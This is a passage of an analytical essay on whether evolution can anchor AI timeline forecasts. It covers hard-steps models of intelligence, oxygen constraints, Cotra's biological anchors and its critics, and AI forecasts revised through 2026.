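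SIA rules out scenarios in which intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, almost regardless of the evidence. It doesn't favor the very easiest scenarios either. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilizations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and aliens might have settled Earth before we appeared. Because SIA rules out the hardest scenarios without any biological evidence, we should also consider what we can learn without it.

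### What crows and octopuses add

Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Observers can exist without sonar, so if it were very hard to evolve, they would rarely find it on their planet. If we initially think it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, finding it here makes the 100% possibility 100 times as likely as the 1% possibility. The same reasoning doesn't work for human intelligence, but works for any part of it that evolved a second time, outside our own ancestry.

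Octopuses are the best example. Our last common ancestor with them lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Our lineage split from the crows' about 300 million years ago and from the elephants' about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

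If a step normally takes a trillion years, the chance of it happening again within 560 million years is about 0.06%. Repeated evolution is therefore strong evidence that the step was not that hard. It suggests that evolving a crow's brain from a worm's nervous system, which took up most of the time since nervous systems appeared, did not require extraordinary luck.

But species that evolved separately can still have inherited the same lucky development from a common ancestor. Eyes evolved in many lineages, yet all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. That ancestor's nervous system might likewise have had some rare feature that made larger brains possible later. There could also be a hard step between crows and people. Crow brains might be like chess programs, which are excellent at chess but hard to extend to anything else.

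The lack of a second human-like species today is weak evidence that human intelligence is hard to evolve. Even if that last stretch were easy, the first species to get there could prevent others from following. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

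For AI, it matters a great deal when any hard steps occurred. Engineers don't need to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells, and they can study neurons that already exist. If every hard step came before the first brains, progress from an animal's abilities to ours might be fairly easy. Shulman adds that human-level AI might then arrive with little warning after an AI reached the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee.

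### Bad luck or too little oxygen?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how hard the main steps were from their dates. They assumed almost nothing about how long each step takes on average, treating every order of magnitude between about five minutes and 10^19 years as equally likely. They then updated on the fossil record, using SSA-style reasoning to correct for the selection effect.

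The version with three steps (the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence) started with a 27% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. After accounting for the dates, that probability fell to 0.2%, and the probability that the chance is below one in a trillion was 94%.

The first result is more convincing than the second. If steps typically took a few million years, evolution would have completed them much sooner, so the dates count against very easy steps. But the dates fit a step of a hundred billion years about as well as one of 10^19 years, so the extreme figure depends on the upper limit the researchers chose. They defend a high limit by pointing out that if a step needs N particular changes at once, the expected wait grows as 2^N. Enormous waits are therefore possible, but this doesn't show that any of these steps needed such a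 combination.

Mills and colleagues question Carter's reason for expecting any hard steps. Carter couldn't think of anything that would have delayed intelligence for billions of years if it was easy to evolve, and they propose a lack of oxygen. For the first 52% of Earth's history, the air contained no more than a trace of oxygen, which probably ruled out complex cells and animals. Oxygen settled near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. People need at least 53–59% of today's level, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and an open fire needs about 88%.

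They also doubt that steps which seem to have happened only once were improbable. The first lineage to succeed may have filled all the available space, or others may have succeeded and later died out. Plants get their energy from structures descended from a bacterium that an ancestor absorbed more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium, 90 to 140 million years ago. Its group has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had died out long ago, we would probably never have known about it.

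Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that intelligence could not begin to evolve until vertebrates lived on land, which had to wait for oxygen. This made fast steps more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability remained on chances below one in a trillion. That figure depends on the same upper limit, so it does little to answer Mills.

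In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson makes a better objection. The major steps are roughly evenly spaced, and the time between them is similar to the time Earth has left. Hard steps would explain both facts, and without them the match looks like a coincidence. But the spacing is more even than the hard-steps model predicts. Random dates tend to cluster, and Hanson's calculations give gaps with a standard deviation of at least 76% of their average. The five candidates that Mills and colleagues consider have gaps averaging 840 million years, with a standard deviation of only 200 to 400 million. Five events can't settle the matter, especially when researchers choose them partly for their spacing, but they support the model less than Hanson suggests.

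Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted that model. They have shown that oxygen delayed complex life, but not that the steps were easy once there was enough oxygen. The rise of oxygen might itself have been a stroke of luck. Telescopes may eventually help test their account, which predicts that older Earth-like planets will commonly have oxygen-rich air.

### What happens to T

Carter also suggests why T could be far too long. He calculated from the speed at which useful genes spread that evolution could have produced humans in under 100,000 years if selection had always pushed strongly towards them. Most of the actual time went on adapting to changing conditions, sometimes by reversing course, as when land animals returned to the sea.

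This is too optimistic because it treats genes as independent and ignores the limits on how many of them selection can improve at once. Even MacKay's generous model of sexual reproduction would need more than 30,000 generations for a genome of a billion bits. But Carter's point that evolution spent much of its time on something else doesn't depend on the exact figure.

The table shows what each view does to T, counting from the first nervous systems and using Minsky's speed-up factor of one million.

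| View | T | T divided by one million |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's time was typical | 600 million years | 600 years |
| All hard steps came before nervous systems | 600 million years | 600 years |
| Part of the time was waiting for oxygen | 400–600 million years | 400–600 years |
| Brains needed one hard step that averages a trillion years | 1 trillion years | 1 million years |
| Selection could have aimed steadily at humans (Carter) | under 100,000 years | under six weeks |

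The oxygen row gives a range because nervous systems kept evolving while oxygen was still rising, so waiting and searching overlapped. Oxygen matters much more if we start from the first life, because up to 3.4 of the 3.8 billion years could then have been spent waiting for it.

These corrections change the forecast only if the speed-up factor is calculated independently of T. If 170 million of the years behind Moravec's factor were spent waiting for oxygen, the factor falls from 8.8 million to about 6 million, but the forecast is still 65 years.

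By contrast, a hard step that machines have yet to take would affect the forecast no matter how we measured T. Machines could improve steadily for decades and then stall at it, and we couldn't predict the stall from their earlier progress. But a step that is hard for evolution need not be hard for people. Shulman's examples are supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are relatively easy for modern engineers. Engineers trying to build intelligence also have billions of working brains to study.

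## How have forecasts based on evolution fared, and what do they say now?

In 1978, Moravec used his ratio of ten million to forecast truly smart machines by 2010. In 1988, he reached the same date by a different method. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec estimated in his book *Mind Children* that a human brain performs 10 trillion operations per second, and he predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, so the hardware forecast was very good, but human-level AI didn't arrive with the hardware.

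Yudkowsky also remembers someone on the internet, around 2006, who estimated that all brains before modern humans had done about 10^43 operations in total, and concluded that AGI wouldn't come any time soon. Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run a brain, and left out any needed to find out how to build one. The later estimate assumed that engineers would have to search as blindly as evolution did. Cotra's 2020 forecast covered both possibilities and several in between.

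### From computation to dates

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and in what year a developer could afford that much. Cotra answered the first question with six estimates drawn from biology, weighted by plausibility. The table follows Epoch AI's summary of the report.

| What training is assumed to need | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
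|---|---|---|
| The computation one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A network with a brain's processing power, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| The same processing power, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| A network with a brain's processing power, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| A network with a brain's processing power, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
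| The computation of all nervous systems over evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| Much more than these estimates suggest | – | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how long a model has to work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A short horizon runs from a second to about 17 minutes, a medium one up to 12 days and a long one up to 32 years. Training takes more computation with longer horizons because each training step does. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

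For the date, Cotra projected three trends. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, which would take 50 years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between the estimates. If we take two and a half years for algorithms too, the yearly growth is

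1.32 (cheaper hardware) × 1.41 (more spending) × 1.32 (better algorithms) ≈ 2.5

The product is the growth in effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of current methods relative to older ones. For example, if new methods need a third as much computation as old ones for the same result, a run of 10^27 FLOP counts as 3×10^27 FLOP.

Together, the estimates and trends gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The chance reached 50% in 2052, or in about 2090 using the evolution anchor alone.

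Evolution had little influence on the headline date. If we drop the evolution anchor and scale up the other weights to compensate, the chance by 2050 rises from 47% to at most 52%, and the date of even odds moves from 2052 to about 2049.

The evolution anchor was more useful as a cautious upper limit, even for someone who distrusted every comparison with a single brain. Epoch AI describes the whole approach as a "soft upper bound", because training one giant model with 2020 methods is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI. Cotra thought the model's probabilities for later dates were too low, because she expected researchers to find other ways if the wait was long. She thought its probabilities for the next few years were too high, because regulation or unforeseen obstacles could cause delays.

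### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation looks reasonable only because we don't know how either a brain or a future AGI turns computation into intelligence.

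In Yudkowsky's account, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. Evolution gives one data point on the third, the computing power needed by a search with no knowledge of how to build minds.

Yudkowsky thought the evolutionary total was bound to be too high, since knowledge mostly accumulates. He suggested that anyone who insisted on using biology should imagine a scale from the computation of all evolution down to that of one brain. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker way to get AGI than to evolve programs on it, which would have taken 10^43 operations. He thought gradient descent had since lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, towards that of one brain. He expected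 further reductions but didn't think anyone could predict when they would come.

Cotra's model did allow for better methods, by halving the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, applied to the past, this rate implies that programmers in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016, with 8 to 16 times its computing power. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers, and much larger computers wouldn't have solved that problem. Some discoveries make possible what no affordable amount of computation could do before. Cotra had considered such breakthroughs separately from steady progress, but a single halving time can't represent them.

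Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had asked Cotra for the report, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report didn't make, such as that developers would actually build transformative AI in the way it described, or that its dates should settle anyone's overall view. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics had pointed out but still found the method valuable for setting limits on AI timelines.

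Yudkowsky's essay is an imaginary dialogue, and he gives the foundation's side a good argument on this point. If the estimate is bound to be too high, it is a useful upper limit. If it might be too low, Yudkowsky can't also say that it is bound to be too high. He admits there is "some justice" in this and makes two separate claims, that the biological estimate would tell us very little either way and that he had other reasons to think 2050 was too late.

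He also doubted the upper limit, because it holds only if the method works at all when scaled up. He guessed that a scaled-up GPT-3 would soon level off and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4. They don't quite test his guess, since developers also added reinforcement learning and let the models reason at length before answering. But developers still train large neural networks by gradient descent, and that approach has gone much further than he expected.

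The 20-watt argument has held up better. Computation has turned out to be a good predictor of AI progress, but researchers learned this by comparing AI models with each other. That finding doesn't depend on any estimate of how much computation evolution did, so it isn't evidence for the estimate of 10^41.

### Why the date was too late

The blogger Scott Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with later data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who collected measurements from Epoch AI. Crox assessed a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. That addition moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

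Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close. They made a small error by leaving out the increasing length of training runs. They also badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting it to multiply effective computation by 1.3 each year, when the measured figure was 3.0.

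Alexander's review gives 3.6-fold a year both as the growth that the forecasters expected in effective computation and as the growth that Epoch AI measured in physical computation, before counting better algorithms. Cotra's long-run trends come to only about 2.5-fold a year. The higher forecast may include the rapid growth that Cotra expected before 2025, or Alexander may have mixed up the two numbers. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall if the expected growth was 3.6-fold, and a little over half if it was 2.5-fold.

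Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each one matched AlexNet, and recorded the computation required. It fell by a factor of 44 over that period, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers had been able to work directly on that one narrow test. They could not measure progress on training a transformative AI, since nobody had trained one.

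That argument was reasonable, but the adjustment moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Without it, Cotra would have had a gain of 1.7-fold a year, still far below 3.0. Alexander blames the test, matching AlexNet, which was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. Later work found that measured progress can be ten times faster on harder tasks. Cotra had admitted doing "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and spending less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

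Over six years, a gain of 1.3-fold a year makes computation about 5 times as effective, and a gain of 3.0-fold a year makes it 729 times as effective.

When Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model, the forecast moved to about 2030. Alexander takes this as a good sign for the method, because correcting one or two inputs brought its date in line with current opinion. This agreement is only limited support, since current opinion could also be wrong and no one has yet built AGI. Alexander also can't tell whether the biological estimates averaged out to a sensible figure by design or by luck. He notes that the model would give almost the same date if it used only the estimate for a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days.

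Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, had pointed out that Cotra treated the growth rates as fixed numbers. Uncertainty about them should have made the forecast much less precise. Because the model left out that uncertainty, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

### How far away is evolution's total?

If the trend in the largest training runs has continued, they reach about 5×10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, which is 13.3 orders of magnitude short of Cotra's estimate of 10^41 for evolution's total. Closing that gap would take 13 years if training compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or 24 years at 3.6-fold. Alexander's review gives a total of 10^45, which would add another four years at the faster rate and seven at the slower one.

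This calculation leaves out algorithmic progress since 2020. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is an estimate for 2020 methods, so we should first multiply the compute of today's run by the 729-fold gain from that progress. The run is then equivalent to about 3.6×10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. The next table shows when the largest run would reach each of Cotra's central estimates, starting from that figure.

| Central estimate (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude left | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth |
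|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 (one childhood) | none | already passed | already passed |
| 10^32 (short horizon) | 1.4 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 10^33 (genome) | 2.4 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 3×10^34 (medium horizon) | 3.9 | 2030 | 2034 |
| 10^37 (long horizon) | 6.4 | 2033 | 2038 |
| 10^41 (evolution) | 10.4 | 2037 | 2045 |

Developers have already used more than a childhood's worth of computation, the lowest estimate, without producing a transformative AI. The estimate with the most weight falls in 2030, the same year Crox got from Davidson's model. Even the evolution anchor, which once gave a date of 2090, now gives one within about twenty years.

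Faster growth also makes it less important which estimate is right. The lowest and highest are 13 orders of magnitude apart, which is a difference of 33 years at 2.5-fold growth a year but less than 13 at 10.7-fold. The blogger nostalgebraist had warned in response to Cotra's report that such an elaborate model could depend on just one or two of its inputs. If computing power grows for long enough, someone will be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to simulate 500 million years of evolution.

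But growth of 10.7-fold a year probably can't last until 2037. Physical computation contributes about 3.6-fold, and cheaper hardware accounts for only 1.32-fold of that if prices follow Cotra's trend. The other 2.7-fold has to come from spending more or training for longer, and a run that takes years would be out of date before it finished. If the largest run costs $1 billion today, after ten years of 2.7-fold annual growth it would cost about $20 trillion, most of what the United States produces in a year. Spending would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP, roughly $300 billion, in less than six years.

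Effective computation may not grow 3.6-fold a year either. If spending stopped rising and algorithms improved only as slowly as Cotra expected, it would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and the last 10.4 orders of magnitude would take 45 years. But if AI takes over much of the research, algorithms could improve faster than they do now. The dates in the table's last column could therefore be too early or too late, and the dates for evolution are the least reliable because they depend on extending the trends the furthest.

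### What forecasters use in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, still uses effective computation but no longer takes its target from biology. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026), describes how their model sets the amount of effective computation needed for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers. They first estimated this amount from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can do reliably by how long those tasks take a person. They now prefer to estimate it from how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain over working without it is 0.5. The method estimates how quickly this gain doubles and projects it forwards, so that programmers go from working 1.5 times as fast to 2, then 3, then 5 times as fast.

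Three months later the group moved its dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and estimated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They use the term for AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

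They reached these dates in several ways.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July to December 2027 |
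| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that better software alone can keep progress accelerating | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent, because most of them use evidence from the same company over the same short period. METR also wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. The group's own model had done badly too. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Forecasts based on direct measurements instead of evolution can still be badly wrong, but forecasters find out sooner.

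Ege Erdil, who once estimated evolution's computation from sunlight and is now at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that runaway progress would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about what would happen if AI improved AI research while the supply of chips and real-world data stayed the same. Kokotajlo thinks each gain would probably speed up the next, accelerating progress dramatically. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident of that.

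Patel now favors the earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He bases this on how much AI already speeds up AI research and on its rapid progress in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

Forecasts of this kind have recently predicted slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Professional-level forecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as advances they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months. But 18 months is a short test, and a forecaster who had simply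 guessed high would have scored well.

None of these forecasts uses a speed-up over evolution. The one that matters in them is the 1.7-fold speed-up from giving researchers AI, which is millions of times smaller than Moravec's ratio and measures something else. The evolution anchor remains in versions of Cotra's model, where it has a small weight and little effect on the median.

Evolution still comes up in arguments about what AI lacks. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates, and the transcript of the debate links that remark to the LessWrong essay on the head start evolution gave human learners. If the essay is right, today's algorithms may not be as far behind the brain as they look. That would be a reason to expect AGI sooner, but it doesn't depend on how much faster than evolution machine learning progresses.
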